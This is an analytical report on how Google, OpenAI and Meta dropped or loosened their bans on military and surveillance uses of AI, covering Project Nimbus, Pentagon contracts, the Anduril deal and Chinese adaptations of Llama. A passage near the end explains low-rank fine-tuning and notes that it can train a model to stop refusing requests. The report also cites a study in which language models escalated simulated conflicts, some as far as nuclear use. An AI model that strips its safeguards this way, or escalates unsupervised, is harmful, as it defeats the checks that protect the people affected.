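Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI tools. Before Google signed, its lawyers and policy staff warned that customers could use the services for "the facilitation of human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank", according to *Internal Google documents reveal early human rights concerns* (Calma, 2024).

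The Intercept (2025) obtained a confidential internal report in which Google was expected to have "limited ability to identify and ultimately mitigate these risks". The contract could also oblige Google to stonewall other countries' criminal investigations into Israel's use of the technology, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

The terms of the Nimbus contract are in dispute. Google has repeatedly said that it has been "very clear" about the contract and about "the Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy that govern it". Its general cloud terms forbid uses that lead to injury, death or the deprivation of rights. But contract documents and an internal email show that the deal does not operate under those general terms, according to The Intercept (2024). Both accounts could be true if a special set of terms governs Nimbus, but Google has not clarified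 whether one does. In 2025, it declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about what it could see of Israel's use.

According to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Israeli bodies that must buy through Nimbus include the country's leading arms makers, the Bank of Israel, and the Settlement Division, which expands settlements in the West Bank. When a reporter asked how this was consistent with Google's claim that Nimbus did not involve weapons, a spokesperson repeated that the contract was for government ministries using the commercial cloud, and that those ministries agreed to Google's terms.

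Press reports also described a "winking mechanism" by which the two companies would signal to Israel that they had given its data to a foreign authority. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quoted Google as calling the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong".

None of this by itself shows that Google broke the 2018 list. Selling servers and general AI tools to a government is not designing a weapon, and an arms maker could use them for ordinary office work such as payroll. If the arms maker used Google's AI tools to train a targeting system, the word "implementation" in the list might make that a forbidden use, and mass surveillance of Palestinians might fall under the exclusion on surveillance. The internal report matters because Google would have had trouble detecting either use. Google was publicly promising not to deploy AI for such purposes after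 its staff had been told that it would be able to see little of what these customers did with its tools.

### The deletion of 4 February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. *AI Principles*, the document that replaced the 2018 text, contains no weapons or surveillance exclusions but retains traces of the other two.

| Exclusion in 2018 | Text after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google develops AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
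| Weapons and technologies that injure people | Nothing |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Nothing |
| Purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Google will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles |

The promise of oversight also refers to aligning AI with "user goals", which could include injuring people if the user is an army. The word "appropriate" lets Google decide how much oversight to provide. Most importantly, the new document does not list any category of work that Google must refuse regardless of the expected benefit.

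James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of the Google DeepMind laboratory, gave the reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

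Only the argument about competition directly concerns weapons. A risk-management framework covers how a company handles hazards, but not whether it should arm anyone. The spread of AI is a better reason than it first appears, since a company that sells one general model to millions of customers cannot easily promise how all of them will use it. But Google could have addressed this by keeping the ban only for systems it builds to order. Manyika and Hassabis came close to this idea when they wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology.

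Hassabis has made a more general case against fixed rules. In a book about DeepMind, he recalled failing to negotiate a safety charter with Google and said that people who set bright-line principles years ahead will probably "draw the lines in the wrong places". Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes this and disagrees in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. Hassabis is right that a 2018 list could not anticipate models like Gemini, but that was a reason for Google to redraw the lines instead of removing them.

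Manyika and Hassabis announced that Google was "updating" its principles but did not mention that it had deleted the exclusions. Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch objected to this omission in a letter of 19 February (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They wrote that the new language gave no guidelines on what Google "will or will not develop". They asked whether Google was already working on anything that could be a weapon, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before doing work that conflicted with the 2018 text.

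EPIC, which accused Google of breaking its promise, noted that the change came shortly after President Trump signed an order overturning the Biden administration's order on safe AI. In their letter, the senators also mentioned concern among current and former employees. One former employee, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, later told an interviewer that he was "very disappointed". He speculated that Google had feared the administration would treat it badly, but said he had no inside information.

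Google had reserved the right to change the list, so EPIC's accusation rests on the public's reliance on the pledge, not on any promise that it was permanent. Hassabis then weakened Google's position by denying that its principles had changed. An interviewer asked him about Google's agreement, when it bought DeepMind in 2014, not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. He replied that the world had become more dangerous, but that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always been about weighing benefits against harm. The 2018 document did include that weighing, but Google presented the exclusions there as applying "in addition to" its other objectives, so they were a separate limit. Hassabis had also co-signed the post that accompanied their removal.

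### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google's military business grew after the deletion. In July 2025 it and other companies received prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each. Kelly (2025) announced Google's in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service that runs on Gemini. In late April 2026 Google amended its existing contract so that the military could also use Gemini on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) notes that work on such networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

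Google's full contract with the Pentagon is classified, and most public details come from one person who described it to The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) separately confirmed that the contract permits "all lawful use". Turner quotes a sentence from it in which the two sides agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons and targeting "without appropriate human oversight and control".

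*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that this sentence imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses a wish, and a contract lawyer who wanted to impose a duty would normally write "shall not". The sentence also does not cover surveillance of people abroad. Its closing words about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the parties do not disapprove even of domestic mass surveillance if it is properly supervised. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can already lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI.

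Under the reported terms, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with lawful use. He thought OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, signed earlier that year, contained at least some guarantee on domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its text.

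Google told the Washington Examiner that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). It also defended supplying its commercial models through an API as a "responsible approach". Turner considers that description misleading because he expects the Pentagon to run Gemini on isolated servers where Google cannot read the queries. He is guessing about the arrangement, but it would be strange for a classified network to send its queries back to Google.

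### The staff response

In February, two months before the deal, about 250 employees signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any agreement that crossed "basic red lines". Turner, who organised the petition, also wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and an internal review body. Turner said Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who never assessed it. On 27 April more than 560 employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work, and The Information reported the deal hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that about a thousand had signed the letter by early May, and that many colleagues didn't know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them.

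Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security. Mayrhofer's complaint about management gave *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) its title. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, left in October over the contracts with the Pentagon and Israel. She told Biddle that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

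Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned the same month and told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts for compliance with its acceptable use policy and AI Principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. The principles no longer include the 2018 list of applications Google would not pursue, so a review can no longer check contracts against it.

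Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that in November two unions asked a British arbitration body to enable a ballot of about 1,000 DeepMind staff. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

In 2018 Google gave way and promised not to renew the Maven contract about three months after the first reports on it. The 2026 protest has led to no publicly known change in the classified agreement. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Google was also less isolated than in 2018. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight firms with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

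The protesters could also still invoke a public pledge from 2018, in which DeepMind as an organisation, Hassabis and Dean promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that people who keep building Gemini for a military that wants such weapons are supporting them. Signatories could answer that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan said that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone. But the pledge has no "principal purpose" clause to limit what counts as support, and under the terms Google has agreed to, the signatories may never learn whether they have kept it.

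### How much the deletion changed

Some evidence from the years when the list was in force supports critics who regard its deletion in 2025 as the decisive reversal. Google cited its principles when it gave up JEDI, and employees could use that decision to question JWCC in 2021. The 2026 contract would also have been hard to sign under the old text. Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could have supplied it for logistics or for summarising intelligence reports. But if the Pentagon had used it to choose targets, that "implementation" would arguably have broken the pledge, and Google would have had no right to stop it. To be sure of keeping the 2018 pledge, Google would have needed a binding restriction in the contract.

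The earlier contracts suggest instead that the qualifiers already permitted most of what followed. Google rented servers to Maven's new contractor, joined JWCC and signed Nimbus without changing the exclusions. Its lawyers might have been able to justify the classified agreement too, by arguing that Gemini is a general-purpose tool and that the Pentagon, not Google, deploys it. The 2018 principles listed general-purpose tools as a factor in judging Google's involvement.

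The second reading is more convincing for the years up to 2025, when Google became a large military cloud supplier under the original text, but it explains the 2026 agreement less well. The old wording gave Google a reason to insist on enforceable limits, and after deleting it, Google accepted a non-binding sentence. Signing the agreement did not breach the pledge, because Google had removed the list almost fifteen months earlier.

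The deletion may also have mattered for a Pentagon contest that Google entered early in 2026. The $100 million contest was to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, and Google's proposal was among those that advanced. Under the 2018 list, Google would have had to argue that the swarms were not principally for injuring people. It withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, so its staff can still reject a project without a published list. But Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and the public learned of the ethics review only because Bloomberg saw the records.

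## OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses

OpenAI once banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". The ban was broader than Google's 2018 list, which allowed military work other than weapons. OpenAI deleted the wording on 10 January 2024, almost thirteen months before Google deleted its list. While the ban was in force, Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models to defence customers under its own terms. OpenAI now allows national security work that it has approved, and since November 2026 its policy has let it exempt chosen partners from other rules.

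### The old text and its replacement

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of causing physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. Because the ban applied to activities rather than customers, it covered an army's contractors as well as the army.

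The more natural reading of "including" is that OpenAI counted all military activity as high-risk, though a lawyer could argue that the opening words limited the ban to dangerous military activity and so allowed an army to use ChatGPT for payroll. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, later described the rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024).

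OpenAI would not say how it applied the rule. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the American military and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected technology like ChatGPT to help its analysts. Such use seemed to violate both the ban on "military and warfare" uses and a separate ban on "high risk government decision-making". When a reporter asked how OpenAI would enforce its policy in such a case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023).

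The new text told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI's changelog said the edit made the policy "clearer" and more specific to each service, but did not mention the military. The deletion was easy to miss in such a large rewrite. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a note for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, described the new universal rules as incorporating the old restrictions. The Intercept reported the deletion two days after the edit.

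### Banning a field and banning an effect

A ban on "military and warfare" uses covers a whole field of activity, whatever the work leads to, so it excludes an army hospital that wants to translate leaflets as well as a missile designer. A ban on uses that "harm others" applies to anyone who causes harm, soldier or civilian, but somebody has to decide how closely a use must be connected to the harm.

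That connection is often loose in military work. The Information pointed out that under the new policy the military could use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data or to write software. An analyst's report may contribute to an air strike months later or have no effect. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support "operational infrastructures" that did not directly involve developing weapons. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

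A model's advice can also be dangerous, even if the model isn't a weapon. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries whose decisions all came from the same language model. All five models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, escalated conflicts in some form, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The simulated countries acted without human oversight, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model whose advice an officer checks. The new ban might not cover that use, which the old one plainly did.

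The rewrite extended the policy in one respect, adding the use of weapons where the old examples had mentioned only developing them. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the rules still forbade everyone, armed forces included, to hurt people, destroy property, or develop or use weapons with the company's technology. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

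### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

Felix defended the new wording as clearer. He said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped". OpenAI also had particular projects in mind. It told Engadget (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*) that it was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. It said the old rule had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. Makanju added that OpenAI had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

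Both projects are good reasons not to ban a whole field, since few opponents of military AI would want to stop either of them. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and made exceptions for cybersecurity and health. By deleting the ban, the company also allowed intelligence analysis, logistics and planning, which need a different justification.

OpenAI's claim that the old rule was unclear is also hard to reconcile with Makanju's description of a "blanket prohibition". If it was a blanket prohibition, OpenAI may have begun working with DARPA while its own policy forbade the work. DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, the competition OpenAI was assisting, in 2023. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about a possible violation, OpenAI answered that some national security uses "align with our mission". These facts do not establish a breach, because OpenAI did not say when the work began and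 a usage policy ordinarily governs customers, not the company's own research partnerships.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use, told The Intercept that the old text clearly disallowed military work. She said the new text "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law", and much weapons work is lawful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. Their criticism of the clarity argument is persuasive, because the old policy plainly forbade military use, while OpenAI's own spokesperson would not say how much of it the new policy forbade.

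### Military access through Azure

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, about seven months before OpenAI deleted the ban, according to The Intercept (2024).

That October, Microsoft gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. On one slide, it suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training "battle management systems", the software commanders use to coordinate artillery, air strikes and troop movements. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reported that the journalist Jack Poulson had found the slides on a consultancy's public website. Microsoft confirmed the pitch but said it had not begun the work.

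Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises a Wired report in which unnamed sources said the Pentagon also tested OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023. Microsoft confirmed that it made the Azure service available to the US government that year, but did not say when the Pentagon gained access. It said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025. The evidence is therefore strong that Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to the military while the ban was in force, but weaker that the Pentagon tested them, because that claim comes from anonymous sources. None of these reports documents battlefield use in that period.

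Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies applied if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. By that account, a Pentagon office using Azure did not break OpenAI's rules, because it had never agreed to them.

OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeous said in April 2024 that the company had taken no part in Microsoft's presentation and had sold no tools to the Defense Department. She also said it had no partnerships with defence agencies "to make use of our API or ChatGPT" for the purposes in the slides. These statements can all be true, but they cover only OpenAI's direct dealings and leave out sales by Microsoft. OpenAI had also given its own presentation at the Los Angeles seminar, while its policy still contained the ban.

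Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how its policy is read. NBC San Diego reported the old rule as one about the use of OpenAI's "models", which are the same whether OpenAI or Microsoft sells them, so someone reading the policy would reasonably have concluded that armies could not use GPT-4 at all. As a contract term, however, the policy bound only those who accepted OpenAI's terms, and on that reading the Azure sales were within its wording. OpenAI could have prevented the misunderstanding by stating that its rules did not apply to customers who bought its models from Microsoft.

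Microsoft's resale of OpenAI's tools remained an important route for militaries after OpenAI deleted the ban. The Intercept reported in October 2024 on a document in which US Africa Command called Microsoft's Azure, which includes OpenAI's tools, the only cloud that met its needs. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the October 2023 Hamas attack (Fortune, 2025). That figure combines the two companies' products, and the peak came two months after the deletion, so it does not show how much anyone used OpenAI's models under the ban.

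### The partnership with Anduril

During 2024 OpenAI also sought government business more directly. It partnered with Carahsoft, the reseller that also carries Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2024). On 4 December it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described the deal as OpenAI's most significant move into defence so far.

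OpenAI and Anduril wanted to improve systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. They aimed to help those systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to their announcement in ASDNews, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that they planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. Quartz reported that the models would process urgent data quickly and reduce the burden on human operators.

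OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the partnership by saying that OpenAI supported "U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values". After employees raised ethical concerns internally, he stood by the decision and said the company was proud to help keep safe "the people who risk their lives" for the country, according to GZERO Media. These are reasons to think the work was worthwhile, but they do not establish whether it complied with a policy that banned developing or using weapons and made no exception for defensive ones.

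The January 2024 policy was still in force, since OpenAI's changelog records no further revision until 29 January 2025. OpenAI could argue that shooting down a drone injures nobody because it has no crew. That argument addresses the ban on injuring people but not the bans on destroying property and on weapons, and a device that brings down aircraft is ordinarily a weapon. The announcement also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats facing troops, though it said the joint work would focus on unmanned ones.

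A better defence is that OpenAI's models would only detect and describe threats, while Anduril's equipment and its operators did the shooting. Suchman had anticipated that argument eleven months earlier. The argument fits the words "detect" and "assess" well, but "respond" could include choosing which drone to hit or aiming at it. The partnership would be hard to reconcile with the ban on using weapons if the models did either, but was arguably within the wording if they only alerted an operator. The old text would have prohibited both versions, because air defence is plainly military.

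OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract in 2025, a prototype deal worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

### The policies of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October that year, barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This partly restored the old ban on a field of use, but allowed exceptions with OpenAI's permission. The policy also widened the weapons rule to "weapons development, procurement, or use" and specified that it included conventional weapons.

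OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, repeats the weapons rule word for word. But it adds a paragraph to the 2025 text, headed "OpenAI-approved use", that allows the company to grant specific partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". The paragraph does not list those restrictions, so the weapons rule may be one of them.

Approved national security customers must still comply with OpenAI's separate principles for national security partnerships. In these, OpenAI states that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but require "heightened scrutiny". It also rejects a firm line between offence and defence, a distinction Altman had relied on to argue for the Anduril deal.

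The principles rule out systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization". They do not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", only that people make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the duration and other limits. A drone that picked its own targets within those limits might therefore be allowed, even though it would be a fully autonomous weapon.

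Both policies have the same general surveillance rule, which forbids customers to monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. The principles add a ban on "mass domestic surveillance", which covers a government's own population and other people within its jurisdiction, but not people abroad. In January 2024, OpenAI had told reporters that its policy did not allow "communications surveillance", with no such geographical limit.

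OpenAI also left its face recognition rules unchanged. Under both policies, customers may never use its services for "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" or for "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". These rules apply to every customer in every country, unlike Microsoft's ban for American police. The consent rule would normally exclude a police mugshot database, even for searches with a stored photograph. The second rule does not cover one-to-one matching at a passport gate if the traveller stands at the gate and takes part in the check. The word "never" suggests that OpenAI will not make exceptions to these rules, but the 2026 paragraph on exceptions does not expressly protect them.

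The newer policy is stricter for police in one way, because it adds law enforcement to the purposes that need OpenAI's approval. It also requires approval for any company that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models. That gives OpenAI a chance to control resellers, though the policy does not say that a reseller's customers must follow OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI published these changes on 21 October 2026, a month before they took effect, and mentioned the national security provisions in its changelog. It was far more open about them than about its January 2024 edit. But it had already made commitments to the Pentagon that were hard to reconcile with the 2025 text. In February 2026 it put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, under terms allowing "all lawful uses", according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Later that month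 it agreed to classified use. Using a weapon can be lawful, but the public policy then in force banned it without any stated exception. OpenAI did keep ChatGPT's standard safeguards on GenAI.mil, and the contract terms alone do not show that anyone used the model for weapons.

Outsiders will struggle to learn how OpenAI uses its discretion. In the principles, OpenAI compares its future decisions to "case law", but it promises to share those precedents only "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations.

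### Drone footage under each policy

Suppose an air force analyst uses OpenAI's service directly and asks a model to summarise six hours of drone footage from abroad. The air force might be looking for people stranded by a flood or choosing a building to bomb.

| Policy in force | Finding flood survivors | Choosing a building to bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | Barred as military use | Barred as military use |
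| From 10 January 2024 | Allowed | Probably barred as using weapons or harming others |
| From 29 October 2025 | Probably needs OpenAI's approval | Probably barred by the weapons rule, even with approval for national security work |
| From 20 November 2026 | Probably needs OpenAI's approval | Possible with OpenAI's approval, if people keep appropriate judgment over the strike |

The bombing case is marked "probably" in the second and third rows because the model only summarises video. OpenAI could argue that the analyst and the commander, not the model, use the weapon. That argument is stronger if the analyst summarises footage every day and another office later picks a target from the archive. The first policy avoided this problem because it applied regardless of what anyone did with the summary.

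If the analyst had used the same model through Azure in 2023, Microsoft's terms would have applied instead of OpenAI's ban, even to the flood search.

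## Pledges about products that others control

Microsoft could have cut off a Pentagon office that used GPT-4 through Azure, because the model ran on Microsoft's servers. Meta cannot do the same with Llama, a family of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Llama's terms ban military use, but in 2024 researchers tied to China's military described how they had adapted one of the models. That November Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies without changing the ban's wording. Robot makers also lose control of their products when they sell them. In October 2022 six of them promised not to weaponise their robots, after some owners of commercial robots had tried to weaponise theirs.

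### Llama's ban on military use

Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who uses the model agrees not to use it, "or allow others to use" it, for a list of purposes, including activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Meta's examples include "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to the US State Department's export rules for arms. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contain the same clause.

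The clause names no country, so it applies to the US Army as much as to China's. As with OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare", a lawyer could read it as covering only dangerous military work. The list does not mention police. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* clarifies the item on operating critical infrastructure with the example of an electric company that may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but Meta gives no example for "military".

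Meta's Llama 3.2 licence requires users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy". That gives the ban more legal weight than a warning in a model card, the description a developer publishes alongside a model. Model cards "are not enforceable contracts", according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

### ChatBIT and other Chinese military projects

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a tool based on an early Llama model (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and inform operational decisions, and planned to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and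 command.

It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was. The researchers had trained it further on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called "a drop in the ocean". They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes tests in which ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama. In one, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. These results are evidence that ChatBIT was better at answering questions, but they do not show that it has helped to command troops.

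Cheung also found projects closer to combat. Engineers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which raised the scores for their jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. Researchers at the arms company Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. Others studied Llama for police work, such as summarising incident reports, a use that the military clause does not clearly cover.

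Accounts of ChatBIT are inconsistent about which Llama it used. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta published the first Llama. Meta released that first model for research and non-commercial use, before it wrote the Llama 2 policy, so the version determines which terms applied. AVIC's project is the clearer violation of the published ban because it used Llama 2 for electronic warfare.

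"Any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized," Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters, adding that it was contrary to the acceptable use policy. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Meta later dismissed the role of a single outdated model as "irrelevant". Montgomery had a point, because the researchers had broken the rule, not Meta. But Reuters reported no action by Meta against them, and noted that the company had few ways to enforce its terms.

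### The exception for governments

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen companies that would help, among them Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. He wrote about competition with China but did not mention ChatBIT. The announcement was probably not a response to the report, since lining up fourteen partners would usually take longer than three days.

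Some of the work he described was mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI, a company that prepares data and models for clients, was adapting Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The maintenance work might fall outside the ban if it is read narrowly, as covering only dangerous military activity, but planning operations against an adversary is banned on any reading.

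Clegg did not mention the ban. He called the projects "responsible and ethical uses" and wrote that countries were responsible for using AI in line with international law. He described several of the projects as already under way but did not say when Meta had given permission. If Scale AI began before then, it broke the licence until permission came.

Meta did not break its own policy by making the exception, because the policy restricts the people who use Llama, and the owner of a model can normally permit what its licence forbids. The objection is that someone who reads only the policy will conclude that no army may use Llama. Anthropic, by contrast, states in its usage policy that it may adjust the rules for some governments. Meta's nearest equivalent is in its FAQ, where it invites government agencies, their partners and others whose intended use is prohibited to write in, and promises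 to consider requests "on a case-by-case basis".

In late 2024, Meta widened the exception to give access to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, announced the second expansion in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) and wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

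The European extension conflicted with another of Meta's restrictions. According to the FAQ, the Llama 4 policy denies companies based in the EU the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A defence contractor in Munich would therefore seem to need a second permission, which Kaplan did not address.

| User and purpose | Llama 3 policy | Meta's announced position |
|---|---|---|
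| Chinese military institute analysing intelligence | Bars it | Unauthorised |
| American contractor planning military operations | Bars it | Allowed since November 2024 |
| French defence ministry planning military operations | Bars it | Allowed since September 2025 |
| Brazilian army planning military operations | Bars it | Not on the list of allies, but may ask |
| Chinese police summarising incident reports | Does not clearly bar it | None in these announcements |

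The first three users are doing similar military work under the same policy text. After November 2024, Meta's actual rule depended on whose military was using the model. Meta could have written that rule into the policy, and its stated reasons, American leadership and democratic values, would have supported it better than they support a ban on all military use.

### What a licence can do after a download

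A licence can deter a company with assets, a reputation and a legal department, because Meta could identify and sue it. Cloud providers that host Llama may also add their own terms, according to the FAQ, and can close a customer's account. These measures do little against a military academy in Beijing. Meta would need a court willing to hear the case and able to make the academy obey, and winning would still not delete the copies.

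Meta would also have to learn of the violation. It states in its FAQ that it "cannot access, view, or use" the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model unless the user sends or publishes them. The policy gives an email address for reporting misuse. ChatBIT came to light because its makers published a paper, and it might never have been noticed if they had not. Kaplan presented Meta's lack of access as an advantage for allied governments, which can run Llama "without the need to transfer sensitive data through third-party AI providers", but it also means that Meta cannot see what the customers it approves are doing.

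Meta also cannot prevent users from altering a model they have downloaded. The Llama 4 policy forbids them to remove "usage restrictions or other safety measures", but changing a model's behaviour takes little computation. One technique that Cheung found in the Chinese research is low-rank adaptation. Suppose a table of numbers inside a model, *W*, has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million entries. An engineer leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two smaller tables, *B* (5,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 5,000), so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Only the 80,000 entries of *A* and *B* need training, about 0.3 percent of the number in *W*. An engineer can use this method to teach a model military vocabulary or to train it to stop refusing requests.

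Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, also judged enforcement difficult once a model is public. Open-weights licences mostly restrain people already inclined to obey them. Meta's restrictions are weaker against the PLA than against Oracle, which Meta can find and take to court.

Meta has far more control when customers send requests to its own servers. Under the terms for that service, customers instruct Meta to retain and process their content as needed to detect violations of its use policy, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas and last updated in August 2026. The Llama licence does not let Meta look for violations.

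### Newer models and a looser licence

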